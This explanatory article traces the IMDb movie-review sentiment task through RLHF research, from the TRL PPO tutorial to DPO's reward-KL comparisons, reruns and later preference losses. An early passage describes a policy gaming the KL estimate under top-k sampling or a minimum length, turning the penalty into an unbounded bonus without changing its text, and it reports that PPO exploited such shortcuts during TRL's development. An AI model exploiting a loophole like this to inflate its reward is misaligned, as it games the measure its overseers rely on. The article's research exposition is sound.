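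Many text-generation programs depart from those probabilities to get more sensible output. Top-k sampling, for instance, considers only the k most likely tokens at each step. For example, if k is 2 and the reference model gives the top two tokens probabilities of 50% and 40%, the policy can lower them to 30% and 25% and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The program still picks one of the same two tokens, in nearly the same proportions, so the text hardly changes. But each token now has a log ratio of about −0.5. Over 15 tokens, with β at 0.2, the penalty becomes a bonus of about 1.5, as much as the mean reward rose in the 16-prompt check.

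A minimum length opens a larger loophole. To enforce it, the program forbids the end-of-text token until the text is long enough. The policy can then put 90% of its probability on the forbidden token. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the text stays exactly the same, yet each token is only a tenth as probable as before and adds −2.3 to the log ratio. Fifteen such tokens bring a bonus of about 6.9. (Hugging Face describes the policy as lowering the probability of the end-of-text token, but that would push the estimate up.)

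Since this bonus has no upper limit, it can far exceed the classifier's score, and earning it is often easier to learn than writing better reviews. It also disrupts the controller, which treats a negative divergence as far below target and keeps reducing β. This shrinks the bonus but also weakens the legitimate penalty. Weights & Biases reports that PPO exploited such generation shortcuts during TRL's development and that plots of the log probabilities helped the developers investigate.

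The remedy is to sample from the policy's unaltered distribution, so the tutorial switches off top-k sampling, nucleus sampling, and the minimum length. Hugging Face recommends the same settings for all PPO training with TRL. It also advises watching the mean reward and the KL divergence during a run. The KL divergence should stay between 0 and 10.

The log probabilities also need to account for temperature, which OpenAI set to 0.7. When Huang and colleagues left it out in an informal test, the divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

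### What rebuilding the 2019 code revealed

To isolate the difference between the two versions of Adam, Huang and colleagues saved the prompts, continuations and rewards from a run of OpenAI's original program and used them for their new program's first updates.

| After the first two epochs | OpenAI's original program | New program, PyTorch's Adam | New program, Adam rewritten to match |
|---|---|---|---|
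| Approximate KL divergence caused by the updates | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of token updates clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest rise in a token's probability | × 1.23 | × 1.81 | × 1.25 |
| Largest fall in a token's probability | × 0.74 | × 0.40 | × 0.73 |

In the older framework, the small constant in Adam's formula has its full value from the start. PyTorch in effect multiplies it by $\sqrt{1 - 0.999^t}$, where t is the number of updates so far and 0.999 is Adam's usual decay setting. This factor is about 0.03 at the first update and 0.8 at the thousandth. PyTorch therefore divides by a smaller number early in training and takes larger steps, especially for weights with small gradients. As a result, the same value in the settings file produces different updates in the two frameworks, and the difference is greatest when the policy is just beginning to move away from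 the reference model.

PyTorch's Adam caused spikes in the larger model, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its score and divergence spiked together, especially on the sentiment task, and in one run the divergence reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6. At that level, a typical continuation is about 40 million times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The controller could do little about such a spike, because its clip limits it to the same response at 17.5 nats as at 7.2. Huang and colleagues regard the spike as a sign of over-optimization. They also suspect a connection with negative KL estimates, since an exaggerated early penalty could lead training to optimize the penalty at the expense of the score.

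They didn't attempt to match OpenAI's summarization results. A single run took almost four days on a machine that cost $31.21 an hour, close to $3,000 in total, and the results were brittle. The reward went up, but they could not reproduce the policy Ziegler and colleagues had described, which copied sentences from the articles it summarized.

### Running it in late 2026

The original notebook does not run on current versions of TRL. The developers removed the old PPO trainer in version 0.12.0 and gave its name to a newer one, according to the release notes (*Major and breaking changes*). The old trainer accepted rewards calculated by any method, so the notebook could pass it the classifier's logits. According to its documentation, the newer trainer takes the reward model itself, as a network, and calculates the scores.

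People who want the movie-review task therefore install an old version. In 2026, Syed Sarim Ahsan, a computer engineering student, trained a model with TRL 0.11.4, from the last series before the removal, and it is available on Hugging Face. Ahsan kept most of the tutorial's settings but halved the batch size to 128 and used the classifier's probability as the reward. The mean reward rose from 0.37 to 0.98. The worst score rose from 0.004 to 0.897 and the best from 0.994 to 0.996. Because the reward can't exceed 1, nearly all the possible improvement is in the low-scoring texts. The trained model also contradicts its prompt when it continues "I would not recommend this movie because" with "it is entertaining, suspenseful and a fun ride!", a problem that the tutorial's shorter prompts mostly hide.

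PPO has lost its central place in the library, which users download 3 million times a month, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*. In June 2026, the front page of the documentation, Hugging Face's *TRL*, listed the PPO trainer as experimental, and DPO and a newer reinforcement learning method called GRPO as stable. Under the rules in Hugging Face's *Experimental*, the developers may change or remove experimental code in any release without warning, and they don't promise to fix its bugs promptly.

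In version 1.12.0, Hugging Face's *Examples* included a sentiment example for the experimental trainer, ppo_sentiment, which trained a model to continue text with positive sentiment or physical description. These were the two style tasks from the 2019 experiment that the library first imitated, rather than the movie review task. The next release's *Examples* no longer lists ppo_sentiment or the other PPO example, which produced summaries.

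As of December 3, 2026, the newest release of Hugging Face's *TRL* was 1.19.0. Its package description doesn't list PPO among the main trainers, but the list ends with "and more", so PPO may still be included. The description also shows the GRPO trainer taking a reward function as an argument, so a reader could connect the sentiment classifier to it with a few lines of code. The experiment would be somewhat different, because GRPO has no value function and compares each continuation with others written for the same prompt.

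## What did the DPO paper measure with it?

Three years after the movie-review tutorial appeared, Rafailov and colleagues used the same task to compare training methods, including their own, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO pursues the same objective as PPO but learns from pairs of better and worse continuations, without a reinforcement learning loop. Because the task has a known reward, they could measure how much reward each method achieved for a given divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at the same divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward and DPO learned only from which of two texts scored higher. Later experiments have not always reproduced this result, mostly because of how researchers set up PPO.

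### Turning the optimum into a loss

The formula for the optimal policy gives its probabilities in terms of rewards. DPO uses the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Write $\hat r$ for the first term, which is easy to compute for any text. The second contains the sum over every possible continuation that made the optimum impossible to compute directly. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels:

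$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in rewards into a probability, and $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the values of $\hat r$ for the two continuations. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, then the optimal policy's own probabilities predict those choices. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi$, in the place of $\pi^{*}$ and adjusts its weights until the predictions fit the recorded choices. With the subscript $w$ for the better continuation and $l$ for the worse one, the loss for a pair is

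$$-\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l).$$

This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with the reward model's output replaced by $\hat r$, which is now β times the log ratio of $\pi$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues call this the implicit reward, and their subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". They also prove that, as long as the reference model gives every continuation some probability, any reward function has an equivalent of this form that differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

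Both texts in a pair already exist, so the program only adds up their log probabilities under the two models. It generates no text during training and needs no value function. Ordinary gradient training works because gradients don't have to pass through the random sampling of tokens.

As an example, the prompt "This movie" has two invented continuations, "is a joy from start to finish" and "is a waste of two hours". The classifier scores the first higher. The table gives the loss at β = 0.1 for three states of the policy, each described by the log ratios of its probabilities to the reference model's.

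| State of the policy | Log ratio, better review | Log ratio, worse review | Difference × β | Predicted chance that the better review wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| Better review up, worse review down | +3 | −4 | 0.7 | 67% | 0.403 |
| Both reviews down | −1 | −8 | 0.7 | 67% | 0.403 |

In the second state, the better review is about 20 times as probable as it was before training, and the worse one is about 1/55 as probable. DPO weights each pair's gradient by the predicted chance of the wrong outcome, here 33%, so pairs that the policy already separates well have little further influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model degenerate.

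The DPO loss has no separate KL penalty, but β has a similar effect. Predicting a win with 90% confidence requires an implicit reward difference of about 2.2. This corresponds to a gap of about 22 nats between the two log ratios at β = 0.1, but only about 2.2 nats at β = 1. A larger β therefore lets the policy fit the same preferences while moving less from the reference model.

The last row of the table matters for later criticism of DPO. Both reviews have become less probable, but the loss is the same as in the row above because it depends only on the gap. The lost probability must have gone to other continuations, but the loss does not determine which ones.

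### The design of the comparison

Rafailov and colleagues used the 774M GPT-2, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, as both the starting policy and the reference model. The fine-tuning ran until convergence according to the main text, but for one epoch on a subset of the data according to the appendix. The prompts were the first 2 to 8 tokens of reviews. For each of 25,000 prompts, the reference model generated four continuations, and a classifier ranked the two texts in each of the six possible pairs, for 150,000 pairs in total. The classifier's rankings are always consistent with each other, so the six pairs contain no more information than one ranking of the four texts.

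The classifier was SiEBERT, a sentiment model built on RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT. Rafailov and colleagues first tried the smaller default models, which wrote poor text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards. The score is the goal by definition, but their complaint about accuracy suggests that they still wanted it to agree with their own reading of the reviews.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with two simple methods and three versions of PPO. Preferred fine-tuning is supervised training on the better text of each pair. Unlikelihood training raises the probability of the better text and lowers that of the worse one, with a coefficient α on the lowering term, but lacks DPO's weighting of pairs. One version of PPO used a learned reward model, a copy of the 774M GPT-2 trained on the pairs for three epochs. The other two, labeled PPO-GT, used the classifier's score directly as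 the reward. One of these kept TRL's settings. For the other, and for the version with the learned reward model, they normalized the rewards, tuned further settings and used batches of 1,024 continuations, four times as many as in the tutorial.

| Method | Setting that varied | Values | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 | 4 |
| PPO, three versions | Target KL divergence | 3, 6, 9, 12 nats | 12 |
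| Unlikelihood | α | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 4 |
| Preferred fine-tuning | Random seed | | 2 |

The paper gives only the total number of runs, 22, so the split in the last column is inferred from that total. The researchers had the policy continue a set of test prompts every 100 training steps until convergence, and each time computed the average classifier score and the average KL divergence from the reference model, so each run contributes many points to the results.

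### How to read the reward-KL frontier

The plot has KL divergence on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, with the reference model at zero divergence. Points higher and further to the left are better. The frontier consists of the points for which no other point has more reward at the same or a smaller divergence. Comparing whole frontiers avoids the problem with the tutorial's mean reward, which a longer run or a weaker penalty could raise.

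The ideal frontier can rise steeply. Suppose that a classifier only sorted texts into positive and negative, and that half of the reference model's continuations were positive. A policy that kept only those would get a perfect score at a divergence of log 2, or 0.7 nats. Real classifier scores are graded, so the last bit of reward takes more divergence, but a policy at 10 nats has moved much further from the reference model than it needs to just to write positive reviews.

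The horizontal axis can be computed for any task, because the program has access to both models' probabilities. The vertical axis requires a true reward that can score thousands of new texts at every checkpoint. If the true reward were human judgment, researchers would have to pay for new judgments each time or plot the learned reward instead, which would overrate any policy that had exploited the learned reward's mistakes. For summaries and dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues therefore dropped the frontier and counted how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's text to a fixed alternative. On Reddit summaries, DPO won 61% of these comparisons against human-written summaries and PPO won 57%, each at its best sampling temperature.

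On the sentiment task, DPO had by far the most efficient frontier of all the methods, and Rafailov and colleagues describe its trade-off as strictly dominating PPO's. It also beat both versions of PPO-GT, even though they had exact scores for every text the policy wrote.

### Why the gap must come from the optimizer

For any β, PPO and DPO have the same optimal policy $\pi^{*}$, which maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence. No other policy can have more reward at the same divergence, because it would then score higher on that objective. The optimal policies for all values of β therefore trace out the highest possible frontier, as *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) also points out. PPO-GT is trained to reach these policies, so if it ends up below DPO, it has failed to reach its own optimum, and a fault in the objective can't explain the gap.

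DPO, however, does not exactly optimize for the most classifier reward at a given divergence. Its derivation assumes that preferences are random, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so a text with a slightly lower score sometimes wins. In this task, the text with the higher classifier score always wins, whether the scores are 95% and 5% or 91% and 90%. With such labels, a flexible enough policy could keep lowering the loss indefinitely by widening the gap between the fitted rewards of the two texts in each pair. DPO's fitted reward therefore differs from the classifier's score, which can only lower the reward it gets at a given divergence. DPO still performed best in the comparison.

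Another difference between the methods favors PPO in principle. According to *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024), a generalized form of DPO minimizes the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}, \pi)$, while PPO's objective is equivalent to minimizing the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^{*})$. Both are zero when the model matches the optimal policy $\pi^{*}$, but GPT-2 may not be able to represent that policy. A limited model that minimizes the forward divergence spreads its probability over everything the optimal policy might generate, including some text it would rarely generate, while one that minimizes the reverse concentrates on the optimal policy's most likely texts. The reward-KL plot measures success on PPO's objective, so a perfectly optimized PPO should do at least as well there as DPO.

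Rafailov and colleagues attribute PPO's shortfall to its gradient estimates, which can vary widely because rewards for different prompts have different baselines, corresponding to the $\log Z(x)$ term. A learned value function can account for these differences, but learning it can fail. DPO needs no baseline because the $\log Z(x)$ term cancels. The explanation is plausible, but the 22 runs do not rule out poor tuning as the cause.

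The choice of settings may also have hurt PPO. If the runs used the usual controller, a target of 3 nats made the controller loosen the penalty until the policy had drifted that far, even if most of the reward was available at a smaller divergence. Each PPO run passed through smaller divergences first, and those checkpoints count in the comparison, but they come from unfinished training. DPO had complete runs with β at 1 and 5 to cover the same region. In the 2019 experiments, PPO was well below the ideal frontier on a similar task until training went on for much longer.

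The DPO paper did not estimate the ideal frontier, as the 2019 paper did, which would have shown how much reward each method missed. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization* estimates the optimal policy for a single prompt, "This Fox spectacle was a big hit when released in", by reweighting 256 samples from the reference model. On that prompt, DPO gave too much probability to texts that the reference model rarely generates, as expected from the argument about forward divergence.

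### What the reruns found

At least three other groups have since run both methods on movie reviews. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) comes closest to the original design, using the 774M GPT-2, SiEBERT and PPO trained on the true reward. It tested PPO with four penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 0.3, and DPO with β at 0.1. DPO was ahead again. This experiment is not entirely independent of the original, because the group adapted the original DPO code and got help with the set-up from Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors. Its PPO came from trlx, a library related to TRL, so it also compares DPO with one particular PPO implementation.

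In the same work, the group also tried other divergences in the penalty, such as forward KL. Subtracting them from the reward made PPO unstable, because their values vary widely and the value function can't track them. PPO's frontier improved when the group took the penalty out of the reward and optimized it separately. They report no such benefit for the ordinary KL penalty.

The other two reruns are less favorable to DPO. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) used the tutorial's fine-tuned GPT-2 and DistilBERT classifier, with trlx's default PPO settings. DPO beat PPO on win rate, the share of comparisons in which a policy's text outscores its rival's, but PPO had the higher average reward. The paper suggests that this comes from DPO's loss, which compares texts in pairs. A method that learns only which text ranks higher may well win often by small margins, which add little to the average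 reward. In the third rerun, *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) measured an average reward of 0.626 for PPO and 0.617 for DPO. It did not report the KL divergences, so the two policies may not have moved equally far from the starting model.

DPO kept its advantage on the frontier in one close repetition, but it had no advantage in average reward in two looser ones. PPO needed no special tuning in either of the looser repetitions, so it is unlikely that PPO is generally unable to learn this task.

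### PPO after better tuning

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known challenge to DPO. They improved PPO step by step and then compared it with DPO, using harder tasks than movie reviews, which they did not test. Before reinforcement learning, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory programming problems in the APPS benchmark, given five attempts at each. A basic PPO with batches of 64 reduced this to 18.0%, a result that on its own would have suggested that PPO damages the model. Normalizing the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

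With all three changes, PPO beat DPO on every task Xu and colleagues tried. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's better in 30%, with ties in the rest. On CodeContests, a set of harder programming problems, PPO solved 22.4%, the model before preference training solved 15.2%, and DPO solved none.

These changes do not directly explain the result on movie reviews. Rafailov and colleagues already used batches of 1,024, and the OpenAI code that TRL largely follows already normalized the advantages. It is doubtful that a moving reference model would help, because the plot measures distance from the original one. Xu and colleagues show that a weak PPO baseline can reverse a comparison, but they do not show whether the 2023 baseline was weak, or in what way.

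Their results help explain why DPO did so well on this task. DPO did worse when the pairs contained text unlike the model's own. On a safety dataset, 55.4% of its answers were safe, compared with 71.8% when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from that dataset. For CodeContests, DPO learned from programs that came with the benchmark. The sentiment experiment gave DPO better data than it usually gets in practice, because the reference model had written every continuation and the classifier made no labeling errors.

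Xu and colleagues also claim that DPO has a theoretical weakness. They prove that any policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimizes DPO's loss, and they give an example in which the reverse is false. In the example, the reference model gives two answers 50% probability each and never gives a third, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a policy can minimize it while giving the third answer 90% of the time. PPO would never produce that policy, because its optimum multiplies the reference model's probabilities, which keeps the third answer's probability at zero.

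The example does not carry over to GPT-2, which gives every token some probability. The policy DPO finds is therefore also the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, which fits the pairs equally well. In practice, PPO generates new text during training and applies the KL penalty to it, whereas DPO's loss involves only texts in the dataset. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of one answer missing from the pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The last row of the worked example shows the same problem, as probability shifts from both reviews to unspecified other texts.

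DPO's supporters can reply that ease of tuning is itself an advantage. Rafailov and colleagues varied only β for DPO, made several improvements to PPO and still got worse results from PPO. The recipe for PPO was also still changing a year later. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a fixed KL coefficient because most recent implementations had dropped the adaptive controller. It also starts the value function from the reward model's weights and gives a large negative reward, such as −10, to answers cut off before the end. With larger reward models, it lowers the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325. A researcher with a small budget has good reason to prefer a method with fewer such decisions. The sentiment plot is good evidence for that practical advantage of DPO, but much weaker evidence about how PPO performs at its best.

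### Later methods on the same task

Once DPO had set the standard, researchers could show that a new preference method was better by plotting its points above DPO's. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which controls the divergence token by token, reports a better frontier than DPO's with the 774M GPT-2 and SiEBERT. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization* reports that its method, EXO, has a large advantage over DPO when both learn from pairs. The paper also extended DPO to learn from several scored continuations per prompt. DPO's frontier improved with four continuations but got worse with eight, which the paper attributes to DPO's forward divergence.

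DPO ignores the size of the difference between two texts' scores, so it treats a pair scored 91% and 90% like one scored 95% and 5%. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) corrects this by subtracting an offset Δ from the gap between the implicit rewards, so that the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \Delta)$. The offset is the logarithm of the difference between the two texts' rewards. In the paper's movie-review experiment, the reward is 1 plus the probability of being positive for a positive text, and 1 minus the probability of being negative for a negative text.

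On this scale, a positive and a negative text always differ by between 1 and 2, so the offset lies between 0 and 0.69 and the policy has to separate them further than under DPO. Two positive texts differ by at most 0.5, so the offset is −0.69 or lower and a smaller separation is enough. For a pair scored 95% and 10%, the offset is 0.62, which raises the loss in the worked example from 0.40 to 0.65. For a pair scored 99% and 98%, the offset is −4.6 and the loss drops to 0.005, so the method largely ignores trivial differences that DPO would train the policy to enlarge.

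Amini and colleagues trained with 14 values of β and sampled from each policy with two seeds, which gave 28 points per method. They then counted how many of the undominated points came from each method. The offset method produced all of them with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% with 7,500. These shares show which method was ahead but not by how much. The offset method also used the scores themselves, while DPO had only their order. With 5,000 pairs, the offset method reached a reward of around 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4, so large gains are possible at small divergences, as the steep ideal frontier suggests. The divergences with 10,000 pairs were about ten times as large as with 7,500.

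Xiao and colleagues' method, Cal-DPO, addresses the case in which both texts lose probability. It adds two squared terms to the loss that pull the better text's log ratio toward 1/(2β) and the worse text's toward −1/(2β), which are +5 and −5 when β is 0.1. In the worked example, DPO's loss is the same whether the better review gains probability and the worse one loses it or both lose it, but the squared terms add 5 to the loss in the first case and 45 in the second.

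| Method | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.539 | 35.47 |
| DPO | 0.617 | 34.21 |
| PPO | 0.626 | 35.05 |
| DPO plus supervised loss on the better text | 0.627 | 34.08 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.645 | 32.31 |

Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent writing. Cal-DPO has the best figure in both columns, but its lead over DPO is only 0.028 in reward. Perplexity also can't replace KL divergence, because a policy that repeats one common phrase would have a low perplexity and a high divergence. The rewards are also oddly low. Xiao and colleagues define the reward as log odds, so even Cal-DPO's average corresponds to a probability of only about 66%. If the figures are instead probabilities, the best policy went from 54% to 65%. Either way, the policies could have become much more positive, and their ranking might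 change if they did.

A language model invented the most unusual of the new losses. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write loss functions as code, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each and told GPT-4 how well the results did on a dialogue benchmark. After about 100 losses, they tested the best ones on other tasks, including movie reviews. They named their favorite DiscoPOP. Let $z$ be β times the gap between the two log ratios, the quantity inside DPO's σ. DiscoPOP's loss is

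$$(1-\sigma(z/0.05))\,\log(1+e^{-z}) + \sigma(z/0.05)\,e^{-z}.$$

The first part, DPO's loss, dominates when the policy prefers the worse text, and the exponential dominates when it prefers the better one. On movie reviews, Lu and colleagues averaged over ten sets of generated texts for each policy. With β at 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP had a higher reward and a smaller divergence than DPO, though its lead over DPO and the other losses was slight at 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.5 and 1, both methods had lower rewards and larger divergences, even though a higher β should reduce the divergence.

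DiscoPOP failed outright at some other values of β. With β at 0.01, it mostly wrote negative reviews and scored about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in a local minimum, and the formula supports this. At the start, where $z$ is 0, the loss falls as $z$ becomes negative, so the first updates favor the worse review. The loss has a local minimum near $z = -0.12$ and a local maximum near $z = 0.07$, which the policy must pass before the loss rewards favoring the better review. With β at 0.05, the only value used to test GPT-4's losses during the search, the maximum is at a gap of 1.4 nats, which random variation between updates can presumably overcome. With β at 0.01, the maximum is at 7 nats and the minimum is at −12. With β at 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and then dropped to zero, and the model's outputs were no longer valid numbers.

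## Why did it become the standard toy task, and is it still?

By 2024, researchers often tested new preference methods on movie reviews. The task spread because it takes little compute and researchers know its reward exactly. Once the TRL tutorial and the DPO paper had made it familiar, researchers also chose it to compare their results with earlier ones. New papers still include it in 2026, usually alongside harder tasks, but its settings vary so much that readers often can't compare scores from different papers.

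### What made it convenient

The true reward is rarely known in work on human preferences. In this task the classifier provides it, and Rafailov and colleagues could plot whole reward-KL frontiers because scoring every checkpoint took almost no compute.

The task also needs no human labelers. *DIY RLHF*, a small implementation for students and researchers, exists partly because the standard method needs a pool of crowdsourced workers, which a learner doesn't have. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues wrote in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) that having a person judge every sample during training is often too expensive, and that nobody could compare a new algorithm with OpenAI's instruction-following models because the preference data were private. They thought the lack of open benchmarks and code had given reinforcement learning a reputation for being too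 difficult to use on language.

"Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?" introduced RL4LMs, a library with PPO and three other algorithms, and GRUE, a benchmark of seven tasks that include translation, summarization, dialogue and completing movie reviews positively. The movie review task is the only one scored without comparison to human-written text. A sentiment classifier measures success, and perplexity under GPT-2 is used to check fluency. The paper also uses movie reviews to introduce its own algorithm, NLPO, a version of PPO that restricts the policy to its more likely tokens during training.

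Short runs matter even more for research than for teaching, because a fair comparison needs many of them. The tutorial's run took two hours on a single P6000, a workstation graphics card, according to Weights & Biases. The DPO paper's comparison took 22 runs, which would occupy one such card for about two days if each run were the size of the tutorial's. Larger models need much more computation. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) found that DPO on a dataset of tutoring conversations took about ten times as much computation for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as for the 124M GPT-2.

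Anyone can also download the tutorial's fine-tuned GPT-2 and its classifier and use them outside TRL. Two of the reruns of the DPO comparison used trlx, a related library from CarperAI, and one of them paired it with these models. By 2026, people could also download finished policies. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared their method with DPO on movie reviews using a 774M GPT-2 that someone else had already trained with DPO. This saved them work, but DPO's place in their results depends on settings they did not choose.

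Finally, readers need no expertise to see whether training has worked. Feng and Pilanci asked 107 people to pick the most positive of four continuations of openings such as "The movie was so". In a parallel survey about schoolwork, the same people picked the most helpful of four answers about glucose or Carl Jung, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject. But readers can't reliably judge small differences in positivity. For the opening "The cinematography in this film was", all four methods produced praise, and the votes split 30%, 26%, 25% and 19%. In the 2019 experiment, two researchers picked the same continuation only 62% of the time. Ranking two policies that both praise films therefore takes a classifier or many votes.

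### What later work inherited

Later papers give reasons for some of their choices but seem to have inherited others with the task. The tutorial used prompts of 2 to 8 tokens, and Rafailov and colleagues used the same range. They explained why they chose larger models but not why they kept the prompt length. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, followed the DPO paper but cut their prompts to 2 to 8 words, which can be noticeably more than 8 tokens. Zhang and colleagues went back to tokens. The 2-to-8 range has lasted six years, apparently without anyone testing whether a different length would change which method performs best.

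The reasons for choosing the task are similarly mixed. Feng and Pilanci say they picked movie reviews to be consistent with Rafailov and colleagues. Ahmed and colleagues also reused an existing classifier, but they add that it was trained on IMDb reviews and should therefore judge them reliably. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how precisely a method can raise sentiment without otherwise changing the model, and movie reviews let them measure both the gain in sentiment and the drift from the original model.

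Copying an earlier set-up is good practice when the copy is exact. Once Hugging Face's rebuild of the 2019 code matched OpenAI's learning curves, the team could change one part at a time, for example by training newer base models with labels made for GPT-2's text. Later work loses this benefit when it keeps a task's name but changes everything else.

### One name, several measurements

The table lists seven set-ups from 2019 to 2026. The first is the book-continuation task that the movie-review version descends from. Another is *Homework 2*, a university assignment from late 2023 on Polina Tsvilodub's site.

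| Set-up | Language model | Classifier | Prompt | Continuation | Form of reward | Measure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | GPT-2, 124M, trained on books | Six-layer model, Amazon reviews | 32–64 tokens | 24 tokens | Log odds | Average reward, KL divergence |
| Hugging Face tutorial, from 2020 | GPT-2, 124M, trained on IMDb | DistilBERT, IMDb | 2–7 tokens | 4–15 tokens | Positive logit | Mean and median reward on 16 prompts |
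| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2, 774M, trained on IMDb | SiEBERT | 2–8 tokens | | Ranked pairs; classifier score for PPO-GT | Reward at each KL divergence |
| *Homework 2*, 2023 | GPT-2, 124M, trained on IMDb | DistilBERT, IMDb | Up to 64 tokens | Up to 48 tokens | Probability | Average reward per batch, loss |
| Ahmed and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-2 trained on IMDb | DistilBERT, IMDb | 2–8 words | | Probability | Average and worst scores, perplexity |
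| Feng and Pilanci, 2026 | Six models, 82M to 8B | None; people and GPT models judged | Short openings | Same length for all methods | Preference pairs | Win rates |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-2, 774M, trained on IMDb | SiEBERT | 2–8 tokens | Up to 256 tokens | Probability of positive minus probability of negative | Average reward, KL divergence per token |

Differences in scale alone can mislead readers who compare results. If a classifier gives a text a 90% chance of being positive, the reward is 0.9 as a probability, 0.8 on Zhang and colleagues' scale, 1.9 on Amini and colleagues' scale, and 2.2 in log odds. As a positive logit it would be about 1.1, provided the two logits are equal and opposite. Readers can easily convert the score of one text, but they can't convert average log odds into an average probability, because a few very emphatic reviews can raise the average log odds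 a lot while barely changing the average probability.

Scores that agree after conversion may still describe different results. The DPO policy that Zhang and colleagues downloaded earned an average reward of 0.860, which corresponds to an average probability of 93.0%. Ahmed and colleagues' own method reached 93.1%. The two percentages aren't comparable, because SiEBERT scored the DPO policy's texts, which averaged 230 tokens, while DistilBERT scored the texts from Ahmed and colleagues' method, which came from a different GPT-2 model and different prompts.

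Divergences cause the same trouble. The tutorial's target of 6 nats applies to a whole continuation, whereas Zhang and colleagues average the divergence over tokens and report 0.0183 nats for the DPO policy. Over 230 tokens that adds up to about 4 nats, so the two divergences are similar in size although the published figures differ by a factor of more than 300. The changes to the model are still different, because 4 nats spread over 230 tokens alters each word choice only slightly, while the same total over 15 tokens alters each one drastically.

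Prompt length changes the task. Unlike the tutorial's short openings, a 64-token prompt often already expresses an opinion, so the policy may have to turn a complaint into praise. The classifier scores the prompt along with the policy's continuation, and in *Homework 2* the prompt can make up more than half of that text. A low average reward there may mostly reflect how many prompts were complaints.

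Comparisons within a paper avoid these problems because every method uses the same prompts and classifier. Readers can compare only the rankings of methods across papers, and only with caution.

### What researchers use it for now

DPO changes the language model's weights, but in the recent papers in the table, Ahmed and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Feng and Pilanci try to get better text without changing them. Movie reviews suit this work because GPT-2 already writes positive ones. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, its ordinary continuations scored 57% on average, so a method only had to make it write positive reviews more reliably.

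Ahmed and colleagues' method, SConE, intervenes as the program picks each token. Ideally, it would multiply the probability of each possible next token by the chance that a review continuing from there turns out positive:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{positive}) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; P(\text{positive} \mid y_{\le t}).$$

Over a whole text, this means multiplying GPT-2's probability by the classifier's and rescaling. The formula for the optimal policy gives the same distribution when the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and β is 1. SConE therefore targets a distribution that PPO could also train GPT-2 toward, but it requires no training.

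The exact calculation would require summing over all possible continuations, as $Z(x)$ does, so SConE approximates it. It considers only the most likely next tokens. For each one, a second language model quickly drafts the rest of the text and the classifier scores the draft. SConE then uses the classifier's gradient to estimate how the classifier would score similar texts, without drafting and scoring each one.

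The test used 600 openings from IMDb's test reviews, with ten continuations of each. SConE raised the average score from 57.1% to 93.1%, and the average of each opening's lowest score from 12.8% to 84.5%. High scores were expected because the same classifier guided the text and scored it. Perplexity is a more independent check, and it hardly changed, from 21.2 to 21.0 under a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

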